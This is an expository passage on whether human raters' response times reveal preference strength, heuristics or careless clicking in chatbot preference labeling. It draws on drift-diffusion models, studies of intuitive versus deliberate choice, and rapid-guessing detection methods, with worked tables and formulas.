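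People can also be unsure how much they value something. A rater may understand two poems and still not know which they like more. *An Empirical Test of the Role of Value Certainty in Decision Making* measured this kind of certainty by asking people how sure they were of their ratings and by checking how consistently they rated the same item. According to Lee and Pezzulo, people choose more slowly and less predictably when they are less certain how much they value the options.

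*Value Certainty in Drift-Diffusion Models of Preferential Choice* (Lee and Usher, 2021) compared several ways of adding this uncertainty to the drift-diffusion model. The version that best fitted four datasets of food choices divided each option's value by the person's uncertainty about it, so uncertainty reduced the drift rate, as the signal-to-noise argument implies. Adding noise while keeping the barrier fixed would predict that people choose faster when they are uncertain, but they actually choose more slowly.

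Weak preference and difficulty can both slow the same people. In *Cognitive Noise and Altruistic Preferences* (2024), people divided money between themselves and others. They were slowest when a model of their preferences implied indifference, and the treatment group, whose task was meant to add cognitive noise, was also slower.

Deliberation may also change the preference itself. When people rate snacks, choose between pairs of them and then rate them again, they tend to raise the chosen snack relative to the rejected one, particularly after difficult choices. Random errors in the ratings produce some of this change, but Lee and Pezzulo cite an analysis suggesting that they do not produce all of it. In their example, a person rates a chocolate bar and an orange equally high for taste, then thinks about health to choose between them, and ends up valuing the orange more. A slow answer from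 this person would correctly indicate that the options seemed close at first, but would understate the person's final preference.

### When long deliberation means the options are close

People who have thought about a choice for a long time without finding a clear winner might reasonably conclude that it doesn't matter much which they pick. Fudenberg, Strack and Strzalecki (2018) model this idea in *Speed, Accuracy, and the Optimal Timing of Choices*. The standard drift-diffusion model describes the best strategy for someone who knows how far apart two options are in value but not which is better. In their model, the person has to learn both.

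1. The person starts with a normally distributed belief about the utility of each option, with variance $\sigma_0^2$.
2. Noisy signals about both utilities arrive continuously, and each unit of time costs $c$. The noise in the signals is $\alpha$.
3. At every moment, the person compares the estimated utility difference with a threshold, and chooses once the estimate exceeds it.
4. The threshold falls towards zero as time passes.

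The threshold falls for two reasons. New evidence changes the person's beliefs less and less, so it becomes less valuable. And if no clear difference has appeared after a long time, the options are probably close in value, so choosing the worse one would matter little.

There is no known exact formula for the threshold, but a good approximation is

$$k(t) \approx \frac{1}{2c\alpha^2(\sigma_0^{-2} + \alpha^{-2}t)^2}.$$

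With $\sigma_0 = \alpha = 1$ and a time cost of 0.05, this equals $10/(1+t)^2$. We can then calculate what an observer should infer from how long an answer took, if the person's initial beliefs were right.

| Time of answer | Expected advantage of the chosen option | Probability that it is really better |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.5 | 99% |
| 2 | 1.1 | 91% |
| 4 | 0.4 | 74% |
| 9 | 0.1 | 59% |

In this model, a slow answer is evidence of a weak preference and is also less likely to be correct. This fits Konovalov and Krajbich's finding that people had taken longer over answers they later reversed than over those they repeated.

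A slower answer suggests a weaker preference only when the problems being compared are similar. Fudenberg and colleagues expect people to spend longer choosing between two houses than between two lunches with the same utility difference, because the values of houses vary more, so people start out more uncertain and have more to learn. For the same reason, taking three minutes to choose between two medical answers may not indicate a weaker preference than taking one minute to choose between two jokes.

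It also fails when people differ in how much they mind spending time, because someone in a hurry uses a lower threshold. How much a person minds can also change during a comparison, and Fudenberg and colleagues prove that any pattern of thresholds over time is optimal for some pattern of such changes. If a labeling platform made raters wait 60 seconds before answering, for example, they would lose nothing by thinking during that minute and would have no reason to lower their threshold until it ended.

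A slow answer is also an unreliable sign of a weak preference when the quality of the evidence varies between pairs. Fudenberg and colleagues discuss related models in which people know how much the options differ but not how informative the evidence is. The threshold falls in those models too, because people who have learned little conclude that they are unlikely to learn more. They stop because they can't tell which option is better, even though one may be much better than the other. Their slow answers could look the same as those of someone who is nearly indifferent.

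The model also assumes that information arrives at a steady rate. But a rater may find a serious error only at word 540, and an answer that comes late because of that discovery should make an observer more confident that the preference is strong.

### Two good options and two poor ones

People usually choose faster when both options are good, even if the difference in value is the same. In the standard drift-diffusion model, only that difference affects how long a choice takes, so choosing between snacks rated 9 and 8 should take as long as choosing between snacks rated 3 and 2. In two experiments reported in *Considering What We Know and What We Don’t Know*, people chose faster both when the difference in value was larger and when the total value was higher. *Common neural choice signals can emerge artefactually amid multiple distinct value signals* reports the same for choices between consumer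 goods, with the two effects about equally large.

*High-value decisions are made quickly, with no consistent effect on accuracy* (Pirrone, Sala and Evans, 2025) reanalysed 40 datasets and found that, after adjusting for the difference between the options, response times fell by about 3.4% for each standard deviation increase in the options' total value. The reduction was about 4.5% for choices based on personal preference, mostly between foods, and close to zero for choices involving numbers. None of the datasets involved comparing passages of text, so the size of the effect for chatbot responses is unknown.

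Researchers disagree about why people choose faster when both options are good. Good options might make information easier to process, which should also make people more accurate. Alternatively, people might be less careful when either option would do, or their judgements might become noisier, either of which should make them less accurate. *Single-trial dynamics explain magnitude sensitive decision making* describes a version of the carelessness explanation, in which people accept a small loss of accuracy to avoid getting stuck between two good options. Pirrone and colleagues found no consistent effect on accuracy, except that people were less accurate at comparing bright lights than dim ones, so probably none of these explanations is sufficient by itself. Their simulations suggest that a model with competing accumulators and falling thresholds could produce either pattern, but they call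 this result preliminary.

Another possible explanation is that people choose quickly when the options suit their goal, as high-value options usually do. *Goal congruency dominates reward value in accounting for behavioral and neural correlates* tested this by asking people to choose their favourite item from a set on half the trials and their least favourite on the other half, where unattractive options fit the goal better. The researchers concluded that fit with the goal, rather than reward itself, drives the effect on speed.

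If the effect extends to chatbot responses, raters would answer faster when both responses are good, and anyone inferring preference strength from speed would overestimate those preferences. As chatbots improved, raters' preferences would seem to grow stronger even if the differences between responses stayed the same. The effect could also depend on the wording of the question, since raters who are asked which response is more harmful might be fastest when both are bad.

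### Seconds in the laboratory, minutes in labeling

Fudenberg and colleagues note that the choices in the laboratory experiments they discuss take only a few seconds. Lee and Pezzulo excluded snack choices that took more than ten seconds, reasoning that the person had probably lost focus. They describe such limits as standard. This limit and a minimum of half a second together removed 2.8% of the choices.

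The same limit would remove most comparisons of chatbot responses. *PERSONAJUDGE* (He, Qi and colleagues, 2026) recorded 4,200 judgments by 32 professional raters. For each judgment, a rater read a conversation of three to five turns and two possible responses. Judging which response was more harmless took 56.2 seconds on average (median 48), and judging which was more helpful took 57.4 (median 47). These times exclude idle pauses of more than 30 seconds, though a rater may have been reading during some of them without touching the mouse. The 419 seconds that raters took over long answers is more than seven times either average.

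The PERSONAJUDGE data also allow a rough check on whether indifference slows raters down. Raters answered "neutral" in 43.9% of the harmlessness judgments but only 31.1% of the helpfulness judgments. If indifference reliably slowed them down, the harmlessness judgments should have taken longer, but the times were almost the same. This is weak evidence, because the two tasks used different conversations and only ten raters did both. But raters could plausibly be both quick and indifferent, since two polite answers about gardening, for example, are obviously equally harmless.

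Even in faster tasks, the options may explain very little of the variation in raw response times. In *Unpacking Interpretability* (2026), people compared pairs of solutions to combinatorial problems, with a median response time of 10.8 seconds. They were reliably faster when the solutions differed more in complexity, but the measured differences between the solutions explained only 0.4% of the variation in response times. Also accounting for differences between people raised this to 60%.

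When people compare texts, response times also vary because some pairs take longer to read. If reading time varies between pairs with a standard deviation of 10 seconds, and decision time varies independently with a standard deviation of 3 seconds, decision time accounts for 9/109, or about 8%, of the variance in recorded time. Preference strength explains only part of that 8%, because other things also affect decision time.

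Some researchers model the whole recorded time as decision time. In *Integrating Response Time and Attention Duration in Bayesian Preference Learning*, Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked 30 people to compare phone contracts. They acknowledge that their response times include processing the information as well as deciding, but their model treats the total as a function of the difference in value between the two contracts. The model adjusts for each person's general speed, but not for how long a particular pair takes to read. This may be reasonable for contracts laid out in the same format, but chatbot responses can differ in length by hundreds of words.

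Subtracting an estimated reading time would help if raters read everything first and decided afterwards. The remaining time would be a short period of weighing, which the drift-diffusion model might describe well. But raters can also form a preference as they read and stop when they are sure. Reading is then part of the decision, and subtracting the time it takes would remove the information we want. Raters also get evidence in the order the text presents it, and get no more after the end unless they reread something or look it up.

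People may still weigh the benefit of more information against the time it takes to get it when a decision lasts minutes. Fudenberg and colleagues expect this to apply even to choosing an apartment to rent, as they write in their working paper *Stochastic Choice and Optimal Sequential Sampling* (2015). If so, we could roughly expect that a rater who spends unusually long on a pair, compared with their own times on texts of similar length and subject, is more likely to find the responses close. This would not justify using the formulas for brief choices to turn a 56-second label into a number for preference strength.

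## Are fast answers intuitive and slow answers deliberate?

Psychologists often distinguish two kinds of thinking. Intuition is automatic and takes little effort, as when a condescending sentence annoys a reader at once. Deliberation takes effort and uses working memory, as when the reader checks a calculation. If response times showed which kind of thinking produced a label, developers could give less weight to labels that came from a rule of thumb. Researchers who try to infer this usually reason as follows:

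1. Intuition is fast and deliberation is slow.
2. This answer was fast.
3. Therefore, this answer was intuitive.

A fast answer isn't necessarily intuitive, even if intuition is faster than deliberation on average, because people who deliberate also answer quickly when one option is clearly better. *Using Decision Models to Enhance Investigations of Individual Differences in Cognitive Neuroscience* distinguishes forward inference, which predicts behaviour from a mental process, from reverse inference, which infers the process from the behaviour. Reverse inference requires knowing how common each process is and how often each produces fast answers.

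Suppose raters use a heuristic for 20 labels out of 100 and judge the content for the other 80. They give 16 of the 20 heuristic labels in under 15 seconds, but also 24 of the 80 content-based labels, because one response was obviously better. Although 80% of heuristic labels are quick, compared with 30% of content-based labels, only 16 of the 40 quick labels came from the heuristic. With easier pairs, raters might give 48 of the 80 content-based labels quickly. The heuristic would account for only a quarter of the quick labels, even though raters used it just as often.

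### Instinctive and cognitive choices

*Instinctive and Cognitive Reasoning* (2007), by the economist Ariel Rubinstein, made an influential case for inferring the type of thinking behind an answer from its speed. Thousands of students and members of lecture audiences answered questions about games on a website, which recorded their response times without their knowledge.

In one game, a student picks "top" or "bottom" while an opponent picks "left" or "right". The student wins 2 from the opponent if they pick top and left, and 1 if they pick bottom and right. Otherwise, neither wins anything. Top offers the larger prize, but an opponent who is afraid of losing 2 will pick right, so a student who thinks about the opponent may prefer bottom. Of 2,029 students, 63% chose top. The median time was 37 seconds for those who chose top and 50 seconds for those who chose bottom. Rubinstein thought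 top was obviously the instinctive choice.

The best evidence that reasoning takes time comes from a game in which players each choose a number from 0 to 100, trying to guess two thirds of the average choice. Someone who expects an average of 50 might guess 33, and someone who expects others to reason this way might guess 22. The students who guessed 22 took a median of 157 seconds, while those who guessed 20, 21, 23, 24 or 25 took 80. Players have no obvious reason to strongly prefer 21 to 22, so the extra time probably went into the calculation.

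In other games, Rubinstein reversed the inference and used speed to decide which choices were instinctive. People proposed how to split $100 with a stranger, who could reject the offer and leave both with nothing. Lecture audiences took a median of 43 seconds to propose an equal split and 52 to 56 seconds to offer less. Rubinstein took this as support for the idea that an equal split is instinctive for many people. But those who proposed one may also have been quick because they strongly preferred to be fair, or because the other proposals required choosing a number.

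Even in Rubinstein's own scheme, a fast answer may not be instinctive, because the scheme includes a third category, "reasonless" choices, which are close to random. In another game, two players each name an amount from $180 to $300. Both receive the lower amount, and then whoever named the higher amount pays the other $5. In lecture audiences, people who named $300, which Rubinstein considered instinctive, took 72 seconds. Those who named an amount from $181 to $294, which seemed arbitrary, took 70 seconds. Those who named $295 to $299, the answers that seemed to involve the most reasoning, took 96 seconds.

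*The BCD of response time analysis in experimental economics* relays the objection that the faster of two answers may still be slow enough to have involved deliberation. A student who takes 37 seconds to choose "top", for example, has had time to think about the opponent. Individual times are also so noisy that Rubinstein advises against this kind of research with fewer than several thousand people, so a single label cannot be classified by its speed.

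A later study, *Response time and decision making* (Rubinstein, 2013), found that short response times were closely connected with choices that were clearly wrong, but not with choices that merely violated standard theories of decision making. Choices that only violate those theories may therefore not be mistakes.

Slow answers are not reliably better either. The Cognitive Reflection Test has three questions with tempting wrong answers. One asks what a ball costs if a bat and ball together cost $1.10 and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people answer 10 cents, but the right answer is 5 cents. If errors came from not bothering to think, people who answered wrongly should be much faster. *Slower is not always better* (Stupple, Pitchford and colleagues, 2017) found only a weak correlation between response time and accuracy among 391 people. Some people presumably think for a long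 time and still get it wrong, as a rater might after struggling with a mathematical proof.

### Do people cooperate by intuition?

The longest dispute over this inference concerns generosity. In 2012, David Rand, Joshua Greene and Martin Nowak reported experiments in which groups of four people each received some money and decided how much to contribute to a common pot. The experimenters doubled the pot and divided it equally, so each unit contributed earned the group two units but returned only half a unit to the contributor. People who decided faster contributed more, and Rand and colleagues concluded that people cooperate by intuition and become more selfish when they reflect.

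Krajbich, Bartling and colleagues (2015), in *Rethinking fast and slow based on a critique of reaction-time reverse inference*, offer a simpler explanation. People choose faster when their preference is stronger, so the more attractive option will tend to be the faster choice. In their example, an experimenter wants to know whether people intuitively prefer ale or bourbon. If the experimenter offers excellent ales and cheap bourbons, people will choose ale quickly, and ale will seem to be the intuitive choice. An experimenter who offered better bourbons would conclude the opposite.

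They tested the explanation by varying how much each contributed unit returned to every group member. Each of 175 people made one decision at each of three levels of return.

| Return to each member per unit | Average contribution | Quicker half of people | Slower half of people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 25% | 14% | 38% |
| 0.5 | 47% | 43% | 53% |
| 0.9 | 63% | 70% | 58% |

The quicker half contributed less than the slower half when cooperation was expensive and more when it was cheap. At the original level of 0.5, the difference could be due to chance. If quick decisions were intuitive and intuition favoured cooperation, the quicker half should have contributed more at every level.

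Krajbich and colleagues also showed that controlling for preference strength can remove a difference in speed. In one experiment, 25 people each made 70 choices between a selfish and a more generous division of money. They took 2.8 seconds over selfish choices and 3.1 seconds over generous ones. But they chose selfishly 64% of the time, and the people who did so most often were the slowest at generous choices relative to their selfish ones. People who chose each option about equally often were about equally fast at both. After accounting for how strongly each person preferred the option they chose, the researchers found no evidence that selfish and generous choices differed in speed.

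An experimenter can even create such a difference in response times by selecting the questions. In another dataset, 41 people chose between $25 now and a larger sum later, and they took about as long to choose the immediate payment as the delayed one. Krajbich and colleagues then kept only the 140 of 216 questions on which a typical person would find the immediate payment attractive. On these questions, people were reliably faster when they chose the immediate payment (1.15 seconds against 1.26), so someone who saw only this subset might have concluded that impatience is intuitive.

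This argument undermines using speed to tell intuitive answers from deliberate ones, but it doesn't settle whether people have two kinds of thinking. In a commentary on the article, Pennycook, Fugelsang and colleagues (2016) describe intuitive processing as triggered automatically by a stimulus and deliberate processing as relying on working memory. Neither description mentions speed, and both allow a gut reaction to depend on how much money is at stake, although Krajbich and colleagues assume that intuition should be insensitive to such details.

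Rand came to accept much of the criticism. In *Fast but not intuitive, slow but not reflective*, Evans, Dillon and Rand (2015) argue that people are slow when they feel torn, whether they are thinking intuitively or deliberately. People who contributed an intermediate amount took longer than those who contributed nearly everything or nearly nothing. By analogy, a rater who marks a response "slightly better" might take longer than one who marks it "much better", even if both thought equally carefully.

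### What happened when experimenters imposed a time limit

Experimenters can avoid reverse inference by controlling how long people have to decide and then observing what they choose. Evans and Rand (2018) reviewed the evidence and concluded that decision times mainly reflect conflict when people set their own pace, but that time pressure makes people more cooperative.

By then, a large replication had cast doubt on the second conclusion. Rand and colleagues had told some students to decide within 10 seconds and others to wait at least that long. In *Registered Replication Report*, Bouwmeester, Verkoeijen and colleagues (2017) repeated this with 3,596 people in 21 laboratories, following a plan agreed in advance, with advice from Rand. The table shows how much more people contributed under time pressure than after a delay, in percentage points of the maximum.

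| People included | Original experiment | Replication |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 8.6 | −0.4 |
| Only those who kept to the time limits | 15.3 | 10.4 |

The original article reported only the second kind of analysis, in which time pressure seems to have a large effect in both experiments. When everyone was included, the effect in the replication was close to zero (95% confidence interval −2.6 to 1.9).

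The two analyses differ because excluding people who didn't follow the time limits affected the two groups very differently. Only 34% of those under pressure answered within 10 seconds, while 92.5% of those told to wait did wait. The exclusions left only the unusually fast people in the first group, but almost everyone in the second. If fast people tend to be more generous for any reason, the first group will seem more generous even if the time limit had no effect.

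In the Danish laboratory, the 107 participants under time pressure contributed 53.5% on average. The 42 who met the limit contributed 73.3%, so the 65 who missed it contributed about 41%. The group that had to wait before answering contributed 61% on average, or 60% without the 9 who answered too early. Time pressure therefore reduced contributions by 7.5 points if we count everyone, but seems to have increased them by 13.3 points if we exclude those who broke the time rules.

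Including everyone preserves the random assignment, so it gives a fair estimate of the effect of *telling* people to hurry. It may understate the effect of actually hurrying, because two thirds of the people under pressure missed the limit. But the instruction did speed people up. In the Danish laboratory, people averaged 13 seconds under pressure and 27 with the delay. The overall effect was near zero, so if hurrying made those who met the limit much more generous, it must have made those who missed it less generous.

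Experiments that enforced speed more effectively have had conflicting results on whether time pressure increases cooperation. *Is intuition really cooperative?* reports that it did in a study designed to fix the problem of missed deadlines. The article also notes that in an earlier review, none of the 12 relevant studies by groups unaffiliated with the original researchers had found this effect. *Rethinking spontaneous giving* argues that 10 seconds is too long to force an intuitive answer, especially if people have unlimited time to think on the instruction screen. Its experiment put the time limit on the instructions themselves, and people under extreme time pressure cooperated less.

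A developer can make the same mistake with labels. Suppose a company adds a 60-second countdown to its labeling software, discards the late answers and finds that raters now agree more often. The countdown may not have changed how anyone judged. Discarding late answers disproportionately removes difficult pairs, on which raters would have disagreed anyway, and the work of slow readers.

### Two ways to put a heuristic into the drift-diffusion model

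A rater can have a bias without having a separate, faster kind of thinking. In the simplest drift-diffusion model, the evidence starts at zero, halfway between the barriers. Suppose a rater tends to favour longer responses. One way to represent this is to start the evidence at a point $z$ closer to the barrier for the longer response. If $v$ is the drift towards the longer response and the barriers are at $a$ and $-a$, then

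$$P(\text{choose longer}) = \frac{1 - e^{-2v(a+z)}}{1 - e^{-4av}}.$$

When the responses are equally good ($v = 0$), the probability that the rater picks the longer one is $(a+z)/2a$. With a barrier of $a = 1$ and a starting point of $z = 0.5$, this is 75%.

The other way is to leave the starting point at zero and let length add to the drift, as if each extra paragraph were weak evidence for the response. Adding a constant 0.55 to the drift would also make the rater pick the longer of two equally good responses 75% of the time. The table compares the two raters on three kinds of pairs, with a quality difference of 1 in the first and last rows.

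| Pair | Biased start: chooses longer | Biased start: mean time for longer / shorter choices | Biased drift: chooses longer | Biased drift: mean time for either choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Longer is better | 97% | 0.42 / 0.99 | 96% | 0.59 |
| Equally good | 75% | 0.58 / 1.25 | 75% | 0.91 |
| Shorter is better | 36% | 0.42 / 0.99 | 29% | 0.94 |

The two raters make similar choices, so a developer would have trouble telling them apart without recording decision times. The rater with a biased starting point chooses the longer response about twice as fast as the shorter one, even when the longer one is worse. The rater with a biased drift takes equally long to choose either response in any given pair.

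The two raters differ most in their fastest answers. When the responses are equally good, the rater with the biased starting point picks the longer one in 99% of decisions that take less than a quarter of a time unit, but in only 51% of those that take more than one unit. This rater starts close to the threshold for choosing the longer response, so nearly all the quickest decisions end there. In a long decision, noise has time to erase the effect of the starting point. The rater with the biased drift picks the longer response 75% of the time at every speed.

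In real labeling, the distinction may be less clear. A rater can see which response is longer before reading either, but needs time to judge whether their claims are true. The early evidence would then be mostly about length, with content dominating later, so quick answers would favour the longer response more than slow ones would, even if the rater started with no leaning.

In the model, a starting point biased towards one option makes choices of that option faster at every level of preference strength. Krajbich and colleagues found no such difference in the experiment on selfish and generous choices. This is some evidence against a biased starting point, although 25 people are too few to rule out a small one. Their analysis could not have detected a biased drift, because it would have counted the bias as part of each person's preferences.

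### Longer, first and more confident responses

If raters are faster when they choose the longer response, that would not show that they use a length heuristic. People tend to choose faster when their preference is stronger, and the longer responses in the dataset may be much better than the shorter ones.

Suppose a rater has no length bias and a barrier of 1. In half of the pairs, the longer response is much better, with a drift of 2. In the other half, the shorter response is slightly better, with a drift of 0.5. Choices of the longer response would take 0.58 time units on average, and choices of the shorter one 0.91. This difference arises only because the longer responses in this set are better by a larger margin than the shorter ones, but it looks very much like the effect of a biased starting point. A developer would have to compare answers to the same pair, or to pairs with similar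 differences in quality, before concluding that the rater is biased.

A preference for whichever response comes first is easier to detect from raters' choices than from their speed. If the labeling software randomizes the order of the responses, the first will be no better than the second on average. A rater who chooses the first response in 60% of a large number of pairs is therefore almost certainly influenced by its position. But raters could be faster when they choose the first response even if they had no initial leaning towards it, because of the order in which they read. Someone who reads an excellent first response may only glance at the second before choosing the first, but has to read the second properly to discover that it is better.

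A response's confident tone takes longer to notice than its length or position, because the rater has to read at least a few sentences. A rater who can't check whether a stated dose of medicine is correct might reasonably prefer the response that sounds more confident, since people who know a subject often sound surer. If this rater first spends two minutes trying to verify the dose, the label based on this heuristic will take longer than an expert's deliberate one.

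### When the rater really does prefer the shorter response

Some raters quickly pick the shorter response because brevity is part of what makes it better for them, not because they are taking a shortcut. A person who wants a recipe, for example, may dislike scrolling past six paragraphs of introduction, and can see at a glance which response has them. That person's fast choice may correctly indicate a strong preference.

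Another rater may pick the shorter response because short responses have usually been more accurate in this batch. This rater doesn't value brevity for its own sake and would choose the longer response if they found an error in the shorter one. The label still contains some information, because the rule works on average, but the rater has judged short responses in general rather than these two responses. The speed of the answer then indicates how obvious the difference in length was.

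The drift-diffusion model can't distinguish these two raters from their choices and response times on ordinary pairs, because liking brevity for itself and believing that it signals accuracy both add to the drift towards the shorter response. We could learn more by asking what each rater would choose after reading both responses carefully. When raters know that two responses contain the same information, one who likes brevity will still prefer the shorter response, while one who used brevity as a sign of accuracy has no reason to. Position is a simpler case, since hardly anyone would say that a response is better because it appeared on the left.

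Whether a rater's real preference should affect the label also depends on the question. Liking brevity is a legitimate reason to choose the shorter response if the company asks which one the rater would rather receive, but it is a source of error if the company asks which is more accurate, even though the preference is genuine and may be strong.

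## How can careless clicking be told apart from a quick, confident choice?

A rater who clicks without reading produces a label that looks like any other, and may do so as quickly as someone making a confident choice. Researchers who run school tests and questionnaires have faced this problem for decades, because many respondents have little reason to try. They call an answer a rapid guess if it came too quickly for the person to have fully considered the question.

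### Rapid guessing and satisficing

Wise and Kong (2005) proposed an index called response time effort, the share of test questions on which a person took longer than some minimum time. A student who took longer than the minimum on 34 out of 40 questions has an index of 0.85. On average, about 10% of answers in low-stakes tests are rapid guesses, according to Holopainen, Metsämuuronen and colleagues (2026) in *Misclassification Produced by Rapid-Guessing Identification Methods and Their Suitability Under Various Conditions*. People also guess rapidly when time is running out, or when they glance at a question and see that they can't answer it.

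Survey researchers use a broader concept, satisficing, which Jon Krosnick applied to questionnaires in *Response strategies for coping with the cognitive demands of attitude measures* (1991). When a good answer would take a lot of effort, some people settle for an acceptable one. They may search their memory incompletely or with a bias, or not search it at all. Picking the longer response is an example of the first kind of satisficing. Clicking at random is an example of the second, which is the only kind that involves inattention. A rater with low response caution also answers quickly, but uses some evidence.

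The simplest way to find careless answers is to set a minimum response time and flag anything faster. Bowling, Huang and colleagues (2023) examined an index that counts the questionnaire pages on which a person spent less than two seconds per item. The two-second limit began as an educated guess, and small changes to it matter. Ulitzsch, Pohl and colleagues (2021), in *A Response-Time-Based Latent Response Mixture Model*, applied such limits to 2,847 German students who answered short questions about science and the environment. A limit of one second per item flagged 64 students, and a limit of two seconds flagged 401. The median time per item was only 2.5 seconds, so the two-second limit was well within the normal range of response times.

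Limits like these suit one-line statements. For longer tasks, some researchers base the limit on how long people usually take. *Ability Tests Measure Personality, Personality Tests Measure Ability* describes a rule that sets the limit at 10% of the average time for the question or 10 seconds, whichever is lower. If raters averaged 50 seconds on a pair of responses, the limit would be 5 seconds, so even a 6-second answer would pass.

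### Finding the time at which accuracy falls to chance

Tests have right answers, so researchers can choose the limit by checking when quick answers stop being better than guesses. Guo and colleagues introduced a popular version of this method in 2016. For each question, it works as follows:

1. Sort all the answers from fastest to slowest.
2. For every time $t$, calculate the proportion correct among the answers given within $t$.
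3. Work out how often a guess would be right, which is 25% with four options.
4. Set the threshold at the latest time for which the proportion correct is still no higher than that.

Suppose 500 students answer a question with four options.

| Answered within | Answers so far | Correct so far | Proportion correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 seconds | 40 | 9 | 23% |
| 5 seconds | 60 | 15 | 25% |
| 10 seconds | 120 | 48 | 40% |
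| Any time | 500 | 325 | 65% |

The threshold is 5 seconds. The 60 students who answered within that time did no better than chance as a group, which is a reason to treat their answers as guesses.

The method can still go wrong, partly because people who guess don't choose evenly among the options. Holopainen and colleagues cite a test with four options in which rapid guessers favoured the middle ones. They were right 33% of the time when the answer was B and 14% of the time when it was D. The method also works only if engaged people do clearly better than guessers. In Holopainen and colleagues' simulations of thousands of kinds of dataset, over 90% of the unusably high thresholds came from questions on which engaged people did about as well as chance. In simulated datasets without rapid guesses, the method still produced a plausible threshold 13.6% of the time.

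Other methods use response times alone. If guesses are fast and engaged answers are slow, a graph of all the times may have two humps, and the threshold should go in the dip between them. The most reliable method in the simulations looked for this dip by fitting two overlapping curves to the times.

Even the best threshold misses many guesses if guesses and engaged answers overlap in response time. In one set of simulations, 10% of answers were guesses, which typically took 0.67 seconds, as if people had glanced at the question first. Engaged answers typically took 1.8 seconds. The threshold with the fewest errors, chosen by someone who knew which answers were guesses, would misclassify 6% of all answers. Nearly all these errors were guesses that passed as engaged answers, and they made up 56% of the guesses. Real guessers may be easier to catch, because the simulated times varied so widely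 that a quarter of the guesses took longer than a typical engaged answer. In an earlier experiment, Holopainen and colleagues identified real students' guesses from their reaction times in a separate task, and found that threshold methods misclassified between 8.0% and 16.4% of answers.

Fast answers can also be correct. *Identifying quality responses using an analysis of response times* (2024) describes two of 494 Saudi students who took a nine-question reading test. One was a very strong reader who answered every question quickly. The other got the first three questions right and the fourth wrong, then rushed through the rest and got them all wrong. A rule based on unusual response times flagged both students. We can tell that the first was competent and the second had probably given up only because we know which answers were right.

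### What could replace the right answers

A preference label has no right answer to check it against. If a rater takes 6 seconds to choose the blunter of two responses, we can't call the choice a mistake, because the rater may like bluntness.

Agreement with other raters is the nearest substitute. A developer could plot how often labels match the majority's choice against response time, and look for the time at which agreement falls to 50%. This would work best on pairs where careful raters nearly always agree. On pairs where they are split, careful labels also match the majority only about half the time, so the method can't distinguish them from careless clicks. It fails for the same reason on test questions that engaged people answer no better than chance.

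Heuristics can hide careless clicking. If the majority prefers the longer response in 65% of pairs, a rater who always picks the longer one will match the majority 65% of the time without reading anything. Agreement might then stay above 50% even among the fastest labels, and the developer would find no threshold. Judging raters by agreement also penalizes careful raters with unusual tastes.

Questionnaires about feelings have no right answers either, so survey researchers check whether people's answers are consistent with each other. In *Ecological Momentary Assessment of Mental Health Problems Among University Students*, students repeatedly reported how they felt. Students who feel anxious should not usually feel relaxed, so ratings of the two feelings should be negatively correlated. The correlation disappeared among questionnaires completed in one second per item or less, which suggests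 that these students were not reading the questions. Only 44 of 33,626 questionnaires were this fast. Ordinary preference datasets rarely contain related questions like these, although a developer could create some by repeating comparisons with the sides swapped.

### A mixture of engaged answers and guesses

A response-time threshold labels every answer as either careless or engaged with certainty, even when the time is close to the cutoff. A mixture model instead gives each answer a probability of being a guess. According to *Testing the within state distribution in mixture models*, Schnipke and Scrams introduced the first such model in 1997, using only response times. Wang and Xu, in *A mixture hierarchical model for response times and response accuracy*, also use whether the answers were correct, and warn that ignoring rapid guesses biases estimates of both the test takers and the questions.

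We can adapt the model to preference labels. It assumes that a rater produces each label in one of two states. With probability $\pi$ the rater guesses, and otherwise the rater is engaged. Let $y_i$ be the choice in comparison $i$ and $t_i$ the response time. An engaged rater makes the choice $y_i$ with probability $p_E(y_i)$, which could come from the Bradley–Terry model, and $f_E$ is the distribution of engaged response times. For guesses, the corresponding quantities are $p_G$, which is 50% if the rater clicks at random, and $f_G$. The likelihood of all the data is

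$$L = \prod_i \Big[(1-\pi)\,p_E(y_i)\,f_E(t_i) + \pi\,p_G(y_i)\,f_G(t_i)\Big].$$

Fitting the model means finding the values of $\pi$ and the other parameters that make this product as large as possible. Bayes' rule then gives the probability that a particular answer was a guess:

$$P(\text{guess} \mid y_i, t_i) = \frac{\pi\,p_G(y_i)\,f_G(t_i)}{(1-\pi)\,p_E(y_i)\,f_E(t_i) + \pi\,p_G(y_i)\,f_G(t_i)}.$$

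Suppose 10% of labels are guesses with a median time of 4 seconds, and the rest are engaged answers with a median of 50 seconds. The log times are normally distributed, with standard deviations of 0.5 for guesses and 0.6 for engaged answers. If we ignore the choice itself for now, an answer given in 6 seconds has a 98% chance of being a guess, because engaged raters almost never answer that fast.

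Now suppose that one in ten engaged answers is about a pair where the better response is obvious, and that these answers take a median of 8 seconds, with a standard deviation of 0.5 on the log scale. Everything else stays the same.

| Response time | Probability of a guess if engaged answers are all slow | Probability of a guess if a tenth of engaged answers are quick |
|---|---|---|
| 4 seconds | 99.9% | 74% |
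| 6 seconds | 98% | 48% |
| 10 seconds | 48% | 16% |
| 15 seconds | 3% | 2% |

A 6-second answer is now about equally likely to be a guess or a confident choice. A developer who fitted the two-state model without knowing about the obvious pairs would probably mistake most of these confident choices for guesses. The estimated share of guesses could be nearly 19%, when the true share is 10%.

The rater's choice also gives some information about whether they guessed. Suppose 95% of engaged raters prefer response A in a particular pair, and response times are distributed as in the last column. The probability that a 6-second answer is a guess falls from 48% to 33% if the answer is A, and rises to 90% if it is B. This helps catch random clicks, but it would also lead us to dismiss a rater who strongly and sincerely prefers B.

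We can learn more from many fast answers by the same rater. On 20 pairs like this one, a random clicker would choose the popular response about 10 times and an engaged rater about 19 times. A rater who always clicks carelessly is therefore much easier to identify than a single careless click by someone who usually reads.

### When the model's assumptions fail

Strong preferences cause trouble for the simple model because it has only one distribution for engaged times. The model of Ulitzsch and colleagues partly avoids this by letting people answer faster when they are surer. In their data this made little difference, since attentive answers were only about 4% faster for each standard deviation that a person's attitude was further from the middle of the scale. Preference strength might affect labeling times much more, because a rater who sees an obvious flaw in the first line can skip the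 rest of the text. To model this, a developer would need to estimate preference strength from something other than response time.

The assumption that guess times follow their own distribution, unaffected by the material, is also doubtful for labeling. A rater may have to scroll past both responses to reach the button, so even a careless click would take longer when the responses are long.

There may also be more than two states. Holopainen and colleagues describe proposals that distinguish rapid guessing from semi-rapid guessing and partial engagement. A rater who reads one response and skims the other is somewhere between attentive and careless, but a two-state model has to classify them as one or the other.

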